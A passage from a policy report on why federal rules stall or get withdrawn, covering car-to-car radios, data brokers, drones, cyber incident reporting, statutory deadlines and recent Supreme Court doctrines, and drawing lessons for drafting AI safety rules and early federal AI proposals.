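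The loss of spectrum explains why NHTSA gave up in 2023, but not why it had no final rule by 2020. The FCC took the band 46 months after NHTSA proposed the rule, and most federal rules become final within two years. NHTSA's withdrawal notice contains no reason for the delay. A final rule in early 2019 might have discouraged the FCC from taking the band, since carmakers would by then have been preparing to install the radios. Or the FCC might have taken it anyway, leaving cars with radios that had no channel to use. Either way, the rule depended on another agency's decision and on one technology staying current throughout the rulemaking. An AI safety rule that prescribed a particular testing method could likewise become final after developers had switched to another.

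### Data brokers

On December 13, 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed a rule on data brokers, which buy and sell personal information. It withdrew the proposal within five months. The rule would have made clear that many data brokers are "consumer reporting agencies", the legal term for credit bureaus and similar companies. They would then have had to meet the privacy and accuracy requirements of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, as the privacy group EPIC (2025) explained when it condemned the withdrawal. The FTC's surveillance notice also covered data brokers.

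Russell Vought, the CFPB's acting director, withdrew the proposal on May 15, 2025. In a notice of less than two pages, *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2025), the agency gave two kinds of reason and called each sufficient by itself. Its policy had changed, and it was revising the reading of the statute behind the proposal. Commenters had also questioned whether the statute allowed such a rule. CDIA (2025), the credit-reporting industry's trade association, had raised that objection and praised Vought for recognizing it.

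No court had considered the legal objection, so nobody knows whether the rule would have survived. The change of leadership is the more likely cause, since the previous leadership had published the proposal under the same statute. The CFPB doesn't have to follow the FTC's Section 18 procedure, so that procedure can't explain the outcome.

NHTSA had published its car-to-car proposal eight days before an inauguration, and the CFPB published its proposal on data brokers 38 days before one. On January 15, 2025, five days before the next President took office, NHTSA proposed a voluntary program to evaluate the safety of automated vehicles, which it has also since withdrawn. Even a proposal that binds nobody can therefore be dropped after a new President takes office. FMCSA and NHTSA, both in the Department of Transportation, took longer to drop their 2016 proposal to require speed limiters on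 heavy vehicles. Their *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2025) withdrew it in July 2025, after the presidency had changed hands three times.

These agencies had different subjects, statutes and procedures from the FTC, but in each case the leadership was free to drop the rule. Congress hadn't ordered a rule, so nobody could easily sue to make the agency continue.

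### Drones

In 2012, Congress first charged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) with bringing drones into the national airspace, and it set a deadline of September 2015. The FAA describes its approach as phased and incremental on its web page *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*, and says it is still working toward full integration.

Before the FAA had a general rule for small drones, it gave operators individual permissions. It granted its first exemptions in 2014 and did not finish the rule until 2016, according to the timeline in its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026). The rule covers drones of up to 55 pounds, and the FAA amended it in 2021 to allow some flights over people and at night, as Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* explains. The operator must still normally keep the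 drone in sight, which seriously limits deliveries and inspections that can stretch for dozens of miles. Companies that want to fly farther have needed case-by-case waivers. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* describes the new rule, Part 108, as a way for qualified operators to fly these longer routes routinely without waivers.

The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 gave the FAA four months to propose its Part 108 rule and another 16 months to finish it. The proposal was due in September 2024, but the FAA published it on August 7, 2025, almost eleven months late (Ryan 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Because the final deadline was counted from publication rather than being set as a calendar date, the late proposal moved it from January 2026 to December 2026.

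In June 2025, President Trump tried to speed up the rule with an executive order that set a deadline of February 1, 2026, which the FAA also missed. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, attributes the delay to a dispute over which aircraft must give way, rather than to slow bureaucracy. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that wasn't broadcasting its position electronically would in some circumstances have to yield to a drone, which is small and hard to see. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, asked the FAA to keep the existing rules and require drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts its position. The FAA reopened comments on the question in January 2026.

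The FAA sent a final draft of its Part 108 rule to the White House on July 10, 2026. Congress's December 7 deadline passed without a rule, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. By the next morning the review had lasted 151 days, against a normal limit of 90. Since the agency head can ask for more time, the length of the review doesn't show whether the White House or the FAA was responsible for the delay.

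The FAA missed both Congress's and the President's dates for finishing the rule. But it had a complete draft about 26 months after the 2024 Act, while working through a conflict between two groups of aircraft users. That is much faster than the five and a half years the EPA averaged on its toxic air rules.

The drone industry also wants this rule. Without it, companies need permission for each kind of flight, so delay costs them money. On the day the deadline was missed, the industry's trade association called for immediate publication, complaining that operators had "built their plans around it". Companies rarely lobby for rules that regulate them, and AI developers have less reason to than drone companies because they need no federal waiver to train or release a model.

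### Cyber incident reporting

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 is the closest precedent for AI incident reporting. Once the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, has a rule in effect, companies in sectors such as energy and health care must report a serious cyber incident to it within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened. They must report a ransom payment within 24 hours. Congress set those time limits but left CISA to define which companies and incidents the law covers.

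The President signed the act on March 15, 2022. It gave CISA two years to propose a rule and 18 months after publishing the proposal to issue a final rule, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. CISA published its proposal in April 2024, only weeks late, but missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule.

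The main dispute was over scope. CISA estimated that its proposal would cover 316,244 organizations in 16 sectors, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. Commenters asked for a narrower definition of who must report, less record-keeping, and rules that matched existing federal, state and international reporting duties. After these comments, CISA scheduled a new round of public meetings for March and April 2026, but had to cancel them because Congress had let the department's funding lapse. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) predicted further delay.

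CISA held the meetings in June and aimed to finish the rule in September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026), but it did not send the final draft to the White House until October 1. In *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, Wiley advised companies that still objected to request meetings with the White House reviewers, who had often cleared final rules in a few weeks. The draft was still pending on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). The 90-day limit on the review expires on December 30.

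More than four and a half years after the act, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Other organizations can report voluntarily, and in November 2026 CISA gave them a more detailed form. If Congress had defined the covered companies itself and set a starting date, they could have been reporting for years, though under an imperfect definition that Congress would have needed another law to correct.

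The act may still have kept CISA's cyber rule from being withdrawn. The proposal was nine months old when the administration changed in January 2025, and CISA's new leadership revised and advanced it. The CFPB's new leadership dropped the data-broker proposal within four months. An obvious explanation is that Congress had ordered the cyber rule, so withdrawing it would have left CISA in open breach of a statute. The drone rule is weaker evidence because President Trump wanted it anyway. Two rules are too few to prove the point, but they suggest that a mandate does more to prevent withdrawal than to prevent delay.

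### How often agencies meet their deadlines

Agencies miss deadlines from Congress about as often as they meet them. *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley, 2015) covers 2,684 statutory deadlines from 1995 to 2014 that had enough information to judge compliance. Agencies met 47.4 percent of them. The Departments of Transportation and Homeland Security, which contain the FAA and CISA, each met about 40 percent. Atherley's method favored the agencies, because he counted an interim final rule as meeting a deadline for a final one and assumed compliance when dates were vague.

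The rate varied widely from year to year. It was above 70 percent in 2000 and below 35 percent in 2011, after the health care and financial reform acts had created hundreds of complicated duties. The financial reform act alone called for more than 400 rules, and agencies had written 224 of them by May 2023, though some were still not final, according to Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*. Agencies can't prioritize everything, so a deadline probably has less effect when Congress sets hundreds at once.

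Wu also cites an average delay of 386 days past the deadline, and 508 days for significant rules. These averages can include only actions that agencies completed. By early December 2026 the cyber rule was about 14 months late, a delay between the two averages.

A rule that misses its deadline might still have come sooner than it would have without one. Gersen and O'Connell (2008) found in *Deadlines in Administrative Law* that deadlines make agencies faster, but only modestly. A simple comparison could understate the effect, because Congress tends to set deadlines for more important rules, which may be slower for other reasons. Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee matched nearly 350 statutes to the rules that followed. According to PoliSciData's summary, *How Congressional Delegation Shapes How Fast Agencies Regulate*, they found that agencies tend to act quickly when Congress expressly tells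 them to issue a rule. When a statute leaves more discretion, the timing depends more on the agency's internal considerations.

Deadlines have drawbacks. Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies facing deadlines are more likely to postpone public comment by using interim final rules. Atherley cites research linking deadlines to weaker economic analysis, which opponents can attack in court.

Agencies take court deadlines more seriously. Atherley found that they met nearly 80 percent of just under 600 dates set in litigation. In 1993 a union and Public Citizen asked the workplace safety agency to limit exposure to hexavalent chromium, a toxic industrial chemical. Little happened for nine years, and one lawsuit failed. A second lawsuit succeeded in 2002, the parties settled on a timetable, and the agency met both deadlines in it, issuing the final rule in February 2006.

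The 33-point gap between the shares of statutory and judicial deadlines that agencies met, 47 and 80 percent, overstates the effect of court deadlines. Most court deadlines fell on the EPA and the Interior Department, which also meet deadlines from Congress more often than most agencies. The EPA met 64.5 percent of its statutory deadlines and nearly 90 percent of its judicial ones, a gap of about 25 points. The parties also negotiate some court timetables, as in the chromium case, so an agency can seek dates it expects to meet.

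A court can set a date only in response to a lawsuit from someone who has suffered a legally recognized harm. Environmental groups have often met this requirement. It is harder to see who would sue over the cyber rule, since the companies it covers gain from delay and the main user of the reports would be CISA itself. Atherley notes that Congress generally can't sue an agency for ignoring a statutory deadline.

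Congress could instead use a "hammer" provision, a default rule in the statute that takes effect if the agency misses its deadline. If the Household Devices Commission were late, every connected lock would need a manual release until the commission issued a better rule. Lock makers would then want the commission to hurry, as drone operators now want the FAA to. This works only if Congress can write a tolerable default, and an agency short of staff may meet the deadline by neglecting other work.

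Wu proposes relaxing court review for agencies that finish on time. This would suit an agency that wants to act but lacks resources, though Wu concedes that it may never suit one in strong conflict with Congress. It would weaken a check on bad rules just when the agency was rushing. It also wouldn't have helped much with the drone or cyber rules, whose visible obstacles were disputes over content, a funding lapse and White House review.

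### From safety standards to recalls

Decades of losing in court can push an agency away from writing rules, as happened at NHTSA, the auto safety regulator. Congress created its forerunner in 1966 to write safety standards that would force carmakers to develop technology they otherwise would not have. It added the power to order recalls of defective vehicles almost as an afterthought. By the mid-1980s the agency had largely stopped writing major standards and relied on recalls (Mashaw and Harfst 2017, *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*).

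They trace the change first to the courts. Between 1968 and 1978 the agency lost six of ten cases over its rules, including challenges to its standards on antilock brakes and on passive restraints, such as airbags. (The count of six in twelve cited earlier probably covers a longer period.) Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was practicable. But carmakers could sue before anyone had tried to comply, and the standards were meant to require technology not yet in wide use, so that evidence could hardly exist until a rule had taken effect.

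Recalls were much easier to defend. Courts accepted that a car was defective if more than a trivial number of safety-related parts had failed. The government didn't have to show why they failed or that anyone had been hurt. Even failures caused by owners' foreseeable misuse counted. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–1970 to more than 39 million in 1976–1980.

Politics pushed in the same direction. After a court struck down part of the passive restraint rule, carmakers complied with the rest by installing a device that kept a car from starting until its occupants buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned it in 1974, although supporters estimated that it might save ten thousand lives a year. The same law strengthened the recall power and made manufacturers pay for repairs.

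Coglianese disputed this history in Senate testimony in 2013, arguing that the data supported neither the slowdown in rules nor the surge in recalls. Mashaw and Harfst reply that counting rules overlooks what they require. The agency's own figures support them for the early period. The cost and weight that its standards added to passenger cars barely changed between 1974 and 1986 because no major new standard took effect.

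With recalls, the agency gained a tool that it could use quickly and defend in court. It could also use recalls to deal with dangers that nobody had foreseen and no standard would have covered, such as exploding airbags.

By relying on recalls instead of new standards, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration lost the ability to act before people were hurt. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Defective*, written about Toyota's faulty cars, points out that under recalls, deaths and injuries usually happen before anyone fixes the defect. A recall also can't make carmakers add a protection that they never installed. In a 2008 federal survey, only 130 of 5,471 accidents resulted from the condition of the vehicle, and some of those reflected poor maintenance. Standards can reduce driver mistakes or make crashes less deadly, which recalls mostly can't do.

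It is uncertain whether the recalls saved many lives. McDonald wrote in *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?* (2009) that nobody, including NHTSA, knew whether their benefits justified their costs. Mashaw and Harfst agree that solid evidence is missing, though they cite one statistical model in which recalling a car model cut its accidents by about ten percent. The evidence for standards is also inconclusive. Road death rates have fallen sharply since 1966, but NHTSA's own research suggests that much of the decline would have happened without safety technology.

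Congress eventually ordered NHTSA to resume rulemaking in eight statutes passed between 1991 and 2012, all but one of them after 2000. In response, the agency began issuing standards again. But Congress had not protected those standards from court review, and NHTSA mostly chose ones that manufacturers had little reason to challenge. It required technology that carmakers were already installing or planning to install, such as electronic stability control, or borrowed standards in wide use abroad. Between the mid-1980s and 2015, NHTSA lost only one case over a rule, brought by plaintiffs who thought the standard too weak.

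A mandate can disappoint even when the agency meets its deadline. A deadline study would count a rule that NHTSA finished on time as a success even if the rule changed little on the road. Mashaw and Harfst think the agency's habit of following the industry's priorities may have led to deaths, particularly through the long delay over airbags.

With automated vehicles, NHTSA moved further from binding standards. It preferred policy statements, which it called non-binding but might still enforce through recalls. Mashaw and Harfst expected the agency's next legal disputes to be over the blurred line between such guidance and a real rule.

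## What courts now require of a new rule

NHTSA lost its early cases over safety standards mainly because judges found the evidence for the standards insufficient. Judges still check the evidence, but since 2022 the Supreme Court has made it easier for them to reject a rule before they get that far, by finding that Congress never gave the agency the power it used. The Court has also changed how long companies have to sue and how firmly the President controls the agencies.

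### Reasons and evidence

The leading case on arbitrary rules is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), which most lawyers read as approving hard look review. NHTSA had canceled its requirement that new cars have automatic seat belts or airbags, and the Supreme Court held that the agency had not adequately explained why.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of AI licensing, lists four ways an agency can fail this test. The agency can rely on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignore an important aspect of the problem, contradict its own evidence, or reach a conclusion too implausible to be attributed to expertise. A court applying the test doesn't decide whether the rule is the best one. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) explains that judges can check that an agency considered the whole record and gave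 its true reasons, even when they can't judge the technical decision.

An agency's reasons therefore have to be complete when it publishes the final rule, because its lawyers can't supply better ones in court. The test can also protect a finished rule. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court applied it to a repeal, so a new administration that wants to drop a well-supported rule has to explain why.

### Major questions

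In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected the EPA's Clean Power Plan by 6 votes to 3. The Clean Air Act let the EPA base limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction", which the agency read to include moving electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Court said that a decision with such large consequences needed "clear congressional authorization", and that the phrase didn't provide it.

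This makes it risky for an agency to find a new use for an old statute, and the risk grows with the importance of the rule. An agency is safer using a vague clause to settle a minor matter than to restructure an industry.

The Court split over the major questions doctrine in February 2026, when it struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. The President had relied on a statute that lets him "regulate" imports in an emergency. Six justices agreed that the text did not permit tariffs, but they "fractured sharply" over the doctrine's role, according to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026). Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the parts of Chief Justice Roberts's opinion that relied on the doctrine. Justice Kagan and two others reached the same result through an ordinary reading of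 the statute. Barrett now describes the doctrine as simply a form of ordinary reading. Ronald Levin, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, concluded in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) that the doctrine may matter less than people had thought.

That offers little reassurance to an agency writing a domestic rule. The three dissenters, Justices Kavanaugh, Alito and Thomas, relied partly on the President's broad authority over foreign policy, which would not help an AI safety rule. All three had also joined the majority in *West Virginia*. The justices who avoided the doctrine also found that the general word "regulate" did not include a power as large as setting tariffs.

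### Who interprets the statute

For forty years, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. This was the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court overruled it in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

A judge may still find the agency's reading persuasive. According to Mark and Scher, that depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how good its reasoning is, and whether it has kept the same view over time. The last factor hurts agencies whose position changes with the presidency.

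Congress can still leave a choice to an agency. If a statute tells an agency to define "covered model", the court checks that the definition stays within the limits Congress set and that the agency reasoned properly. But Congress now has to grant that discretion on purpose, because a court won't infer it from an unclear phrase.

### Net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should not block lawful content or discriminate among the companies that supply it. The FCC's power to require it depends on whether broadband counts as a "telecommunications service", such as a telephone line, or an "information service". The Communications Act allows heavy regulation of the first but only light regulation of the second. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) traces how the FCC repeatedly changed its classification of broadband.

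| Date of FCC decision | What the FCC did | Its classification of broadband | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Adopted net neutrality rules | Telecommunications service | Upheld, with deference to the FCC |
| 2017 | Repealed them | Information service | Upheld, with deference to the FCC |
| April 2024 | Restored them | Telecommunications service | Struck down in January 2025, without deference |

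The D.C. Circuit upheld both of the first two decisions, although the FCC had interpreted the same definition in opposite ways. It could do so because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Brand X* (2005) that the definition was ambiguous and that the FCC could change its reading if it gave good reasons.

The Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* two months after the FCC restored the rules. On January 2, 2025, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit became the first court to classify broadband without deferring to the FCC, and wrote that it could now "end the FCC's vacillations". The statute defines an information service as "offering a capability" to acquire, store or use information by means of telecommunications. The judges reasoned that internet providers plainly offer this capability by connecting customers to other companies' websites and services.

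The challengers argued that *Brand X* already settled the matter in their favor, since *Loper Bright* preserved earlier rulings that "specific agency actions" were lawful. The Sixth Circuit disagreed because the FCC's 2024 order was a new action. The Congressional Research Service concludes more broadly that orders upheld under *Chevron* may be safe, but a new rule based on the same legal theory is not.

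The Sixth Circuit had earlier suspended the rules because it thought net neutrality was probably a major question. In its final opinion, the court saw no need to decide that because it found the statute's meaning plain. Either argument would have defeated the rules, and more evidence in the record would not have helped the FCC against either.

The FCC relied on an approach that courts had approved twice, but the law changed after the agency finished its rule. An agency starting a multiyear rulemaking runs the same risk.

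The ruling also limits later agency leaders. The FCC can't bring the rules back by reinterpreting the statute unless the Supreme Court disagrees with the Sixth Circuit or Congress changes the law. Likewise, if a court decides that a statute's best reading supports a rule, new leaders probably can't easily drop the rule by announcing a different reading, though they could still repeal it for policy reasons. The FCC probably can't override the net neutrality laws of California, Washington and New York either, because federal appeals courts have held that it can't block state rules in an area where it has no power to regulate.

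### A longer window to sue

The general statute of limitations gives challengers six years to sue over a federal rule. Several appeals courts had counted those years from the day the agency issued the rule. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024), the Supreme Court held, 6 to 3, that the six years start when the rule first injures the person suing. Corner Post, a truck stop in North Dakota, opened in 2018 and could therefore challenge a 2011 rule on debit card fees.

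Under the general six-year limit on lawsuits, a rule never becomes completely safe from a direct challenge. If a rule covers companies above a certain size, a company that first reaches that size in 2035 has until 2041 to sue, and the judge will interpret the statute without deferring to the agency.

Congress can avoid this by writing a shorter deadline for challenges into the statute that authorizes the rule, as it did in Section 18 of the FTC Act, which sets a 60-day limit.

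### Limits on what Congress can delegate

A court can also strike down a statute for giving an agency too much freedom. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has required Congress to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court has not struck down a statute on this ground since 1935.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to tighten the requirement. The FCC's universal service fund uses money from telecommunications companies to subsidize phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The statute sets no dollar limit on what the FCC may collect. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Court upheld the arrangement 6–3 because Congress had specified what the fund was for and limited collections to what that purpose required.

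Congress can therefore still leave technical details and even large sums to an agency, as long as it sets a purpose and some boundaries. Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito dissented, so an open-ended instruction to "make AI safe" would be an unnecessary risk.

### Setting a rule aside for everyone

The Justice Department has argued since 2018 that judges may not vacate a rule for everyone and may only exempt the people who sued. When the government made this argument at the Supreme Court in 2022, Chief Justice Roberts replied that judges on the D.C. Circuit, where he used to sit, vacate rules "five times before breakfast", according to the Congressional Research Service.

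The Court has never settled the question. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the majority in *Corner Post* assumed without deciding that the power exists, while Justice Kavanaugh defended it at length. Kavanaugh pointed out that some people sue because a rule is too weak. An order limited to those people would achieve nothing, because the agency doesn't regulate them.

The Court's 2025 ruling against nationwide injunctions, *Trump v. CASA*, gave the government a new argument against court orders that block an agency rule for everyone. Some lower courts have held that the ruling doesn't limit their power to issue such orders against agency rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* (2026). The Eighth Circuit vacated the click-to-cancel rule eleven days after *CASA*. Dickinson Wright's *Rule Interrupted*, a law-firm note, explains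 that *CASA* made no difference there because the FTC Act itself directs a court to "set aside the rule". That may not settle the question, because the government reads similar words in the Administrative Procedure Act to mean only that a judge should disregard the rule in the case at hand.

The Justice Department has asked the Supreme Court to adopt its view in a case about a rule on surprise medical bills. Agencies could then keep enforcing an unlawful rule against everyone else, potentially for years, Aditya Bamzai, a law professor at the University of Virginia, told Reuters, according to Raw Story's *Trump’s new Supreme Court bid could keep unlawful rules in force for years* (2026).

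A government win would help an agency most when its rule covers many companies. CISA's cyber reporting proposal would cover more than 300,000 organizations, few of which would ever sue. An AI safety rule would gain little, because only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models and each could afford its own lawsuit.

In some cases, courts take the milder step of sending a faulty rule back to the agency but leaving it in force while the agency fixes it.

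### Removing commissioners

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled that the President can dismiss FTC commissioners at will. President Trump had dismissed commissioners Slaughter and Bedoya without citing any cause the statute required, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from such dismissals.

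In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, so anyone who exercises it must answer to him. The syllabus lists the FTC's executive functions, which include issuing rules with the force of law, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court. A commission that writes binding rules for AI companies would perform the first of these functions.

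On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court kept the protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". The Court left open whether the President can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials whom an agency head appointed. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, predicted "chaos" for the courts and agencies that have to apply the decision. In *Supreme Court Rules Independent Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), Gibson Dunn expects more separation-of-powers lawsuits, including claims to a jury trial.

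The ruling affects whether the agency will defend a rule, though it gives companies no new grounds for challenging one. The FTC's new leadership dropped its appeal over the non-compete ban, and a President can now replace commissioners who refuse to drop such an appeal.

Congress still has some ways to limit presidential control of a commission. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, or a supermajority that includes at least one member from the minority party. Either could make a rule harder to repeal, but would also make it harder to adopt. Congress could also take powers back from the commissions, though Justice Gorsuch expects a President would veto such a law.

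A body that only tested AI models and published the results might still qualify for protection from dismissal. The Court said that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and it declined to define the limits. No court has decided a case about such a body, and the body couldn't stop a model's release.

### A testing rule under the FTC Act

Suppose the FTC issued a rule for companies that train AI models using more than a set amount of computing power. Before releasing such a model, a company would have to test whether the model helps untrained people make biological weapons or break into computer networks. The company would send the FTC its results 60 days before release, and it could not release a model that failed.

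Without a new law, the FTC could require testing before release only by calling the release of an untested model an unfair practice. Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair practices, mentions neither AI nor testing. Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that a government approval system for AI models would raise a major question, and they point to private AI investment of more than $100 billion in 2024. The FTC would then need clear authorization from Congress, and the ban on unfair practices is very general.

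The FTC would also struggle if a court avoided that doctrine and just interpreted the statute. The FTC could argue that releasing a dangerous model is likely to cause the kind of consumer injury that makes a practice unfair. Developers would answer that Congress meant to protect people cheated or hurt as customers, not victims of an attack by a third party. The judge would choose between these readings without deferring to the FTC's.

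Section 18's prevalence requirement would create another difficulty. If most leading developers already test their models, releasing an untested one is not prevalent, but if few do, the rule will cost more, as with the click-to-cancel rule.

The other doctrines would matter less. The 60-day deadline would keep *Corner Post* from applying to a direct challenge, and a court would be unlikely to strike down the FTC Act itself for delegating too much. But if a court found that the FTC lacked authority for the rule, it would probably set aside the whole rule, and the FTC could not solve that problem by explaining the rule better.

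The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on military supply, is the other existing statute that people often suggest. Mark and Scher consider it a weak basis because Congress designed it to increase the supply of critical goods, not to restrict products for safety. The President can use it to prioritize defense orders, punish hoarding and collect information. A court that read the Act broadly might let the government demand reports on large training runs, but the power to collect reports doesn't include the power to stop a release.

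### The same rule under a new statute

Suppose Congress passed an AI testing act directing the Department of Commerce to require these same tests. The act would name the dangers, let the department set and update the computing threshold and pass marks, and allow it to block a model that failed. Developers would have 60 days to sue.

This would answer most of the major questions objection. According to Mark and Scher, Congress wouldn't have to spell out every policy, but the statute would have to make clear that the agency could block releases. The objection would apply again if the department used the act to require other tests, such as for effects on jobs. The named dangers and the limited task should also satisfy the rule on delegation.

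Judges would still interpret the words that Congress chose. If the act covered the "release" of a model without defining the term, a developer might argue that it had released nothing, because customers could use the model on its website but could not download it. The department's opinion would not settle the dispute. Net neutrality depended on a few words of this kind, so a careful drafter would define "release" in the act or expressly tell the department to do so.

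The evidence would then become the weak point. Suppose that, in the department's studies, untrained people complete a difficult laboratory task 10 percent of the time without AI, and the department fails any model that raises the figure to 30 percent. Developers would ask why the limit was 30 percent and not 20 or 50, and whether the task was relevant to a real attack. The department would need to answer both questions in its published record. If its studies used models two generations old, developers would say that it had ignored an important part of the problem.

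Mark and Scher expect AI to advance faster than rulemaking, so they want Congress to exempt an AI agency from notice and comment, White House review and the paperwork law. The steps they list for getting approval to collect information under that law add up to 208 days, not counting the White House's 60-day review. These exemptions would save time, but the department would still have to justify its pass marks in court. Without public comments, it would also learn about flaws in its studies later. Congress could reduce this problem by letting the department rely on a reasonable estimate when the evidence is incomplete.

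No statute can remove a First Amendment challenge. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects training algorithms and text that people produce with AI, but not model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They expect courts to allow a licensing system with clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to appeal to a court, in which the government must justify any refusal. A vague pass mark would therefore be open to challenge under the First Amendment as well as under *State Farm*.

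### Rules that courts uphold

Courts arguably still uphold a rule when Congress clearly authorized it and the agency built a full record, although these cases might suggest that judges now strike down whatever agencies write.

Some recent decisions support that view. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court voted 7 to 2 to uphold a federal rule that treats some kits for building guns at home as firearms. The statute behind the rule dates from 1968, long before companies sold such kits online, but it covered weapons that people could readily convert to fire. The Court left disputes about particular kits for later. Its universal service decision also upheld a system that depends on many technical choices by the FCC.

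The defeats mostly fit as well. The Clean Power Plan, the 2024 net neutrality rules and the FTC's non-compete ban all failed because a court found the agency lacked authority. The FTC lost two other rules, one because it omitted a required analysis and the other because it omitted a required notice. No agency with undisputed authority lost any of these five rules only because a judge disliked the evidence.

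But "clear authority" is easier to recognize after a court has ruled. In April 2024 the FCC could cite a Supreme Court decision that called the statute ambiguous and an appeals court decision that upheld the same rules, but it still lost in court. The view is more useful to Congress, which can write clearer text, than to an agency working with an old statute.

A specific statute may not protect the whole rule either. Congress passed a law on surprise medical bills in 2020, but an appeals court struck down parts of the rule implementing it. A detailed statute gives an agency firmer authority but also gives opponents more text to compare with the rule.

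An agency's victory in an appeals court may not last. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Biden administration's efficiency rules for gas appliances, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court threw out that ruling and sent the case back for the appeals court to reconsider (Birle, 2026, *Supreme Court tosses DC Circuit ruling on Biden's gas appliance rules*).

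## The first attempts to write federal rules for AI

Federal agencies started proposing rules for AI in 2023. Congress had not passed a law directing them to, so each agency relied on an older law, an approach courts now view with suspicion. No court ruled on these proposals, because none became final. Most of the binding federal measures on AI that took effect are export controls, which an agency can impose without notice and comment.

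### Reports from developers

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make developers of powerful AI models report on their work. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government question companies about what the defense industry can produce. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that developers were about to begin reporting.

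On September 11, 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of civilian goods with military uses, proposed to make this reporting a standing duty. Each quarter, a company would have had to tell BIS if it was training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, planned to do so within six months, or owned a large enough computing cluster. BIS would then have asked, among other things, how the company protected its model weights and whether its testers had got the model to help with weapons or cyberattacks.

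At full theoretical speed, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take almost four months to perform 10²⁶ operations. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. Anyone who willfully ignores a survey under the Defense Production Act risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The proposal set no safety standard and would not have let Commerce stop a model's release.

Comments on the BIS proposal closed on October 11, 2024, 101 days before the inauguration. The FTC's quickest recent rule took 14 months to go from proposal to final text, so BIS had little chance of finishing before then. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, and BIS issued no final rule.

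The proposal avoided most of the faults of the FTC's surveillance notice. BIS had written out the text of the rule, few companies would have had to comply, and collecting reports is the one use of the Defense Production Act that Mark and Scher think a court might accept. The proposal most likely failed because BIS ran out of time. BIS took more than ten months after Biden's order to publish it, and no statutory deadline required the agency's next leadership to continue the work.

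### Investment advice and political ads

In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) voted 3 to 2 to propose a rule requiring brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralize conflicts of interest in the technology they use to steer investors. The rule would have applied, for example, to a trading app that nudged people to trade more because each trade earned the broker money. The SEC relied partly on the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which lets it restrict conflicts of interest in dealings with investors.

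The SEC defined the covered technology as almost any model or method that predicts or guides investment behavior, and critics objected that an ordinary spreadsheet might qualify. In 2024 the agency put a revised proposal on its agenda but never published one. In June 2025, under a new chair, it withdrew the original along with 13 other proposals. The SEC had about 18 months before the change of president, long enough to finish most rules, so the proposal's breadth probably contributed more to its failure than it did in Commerce's case.

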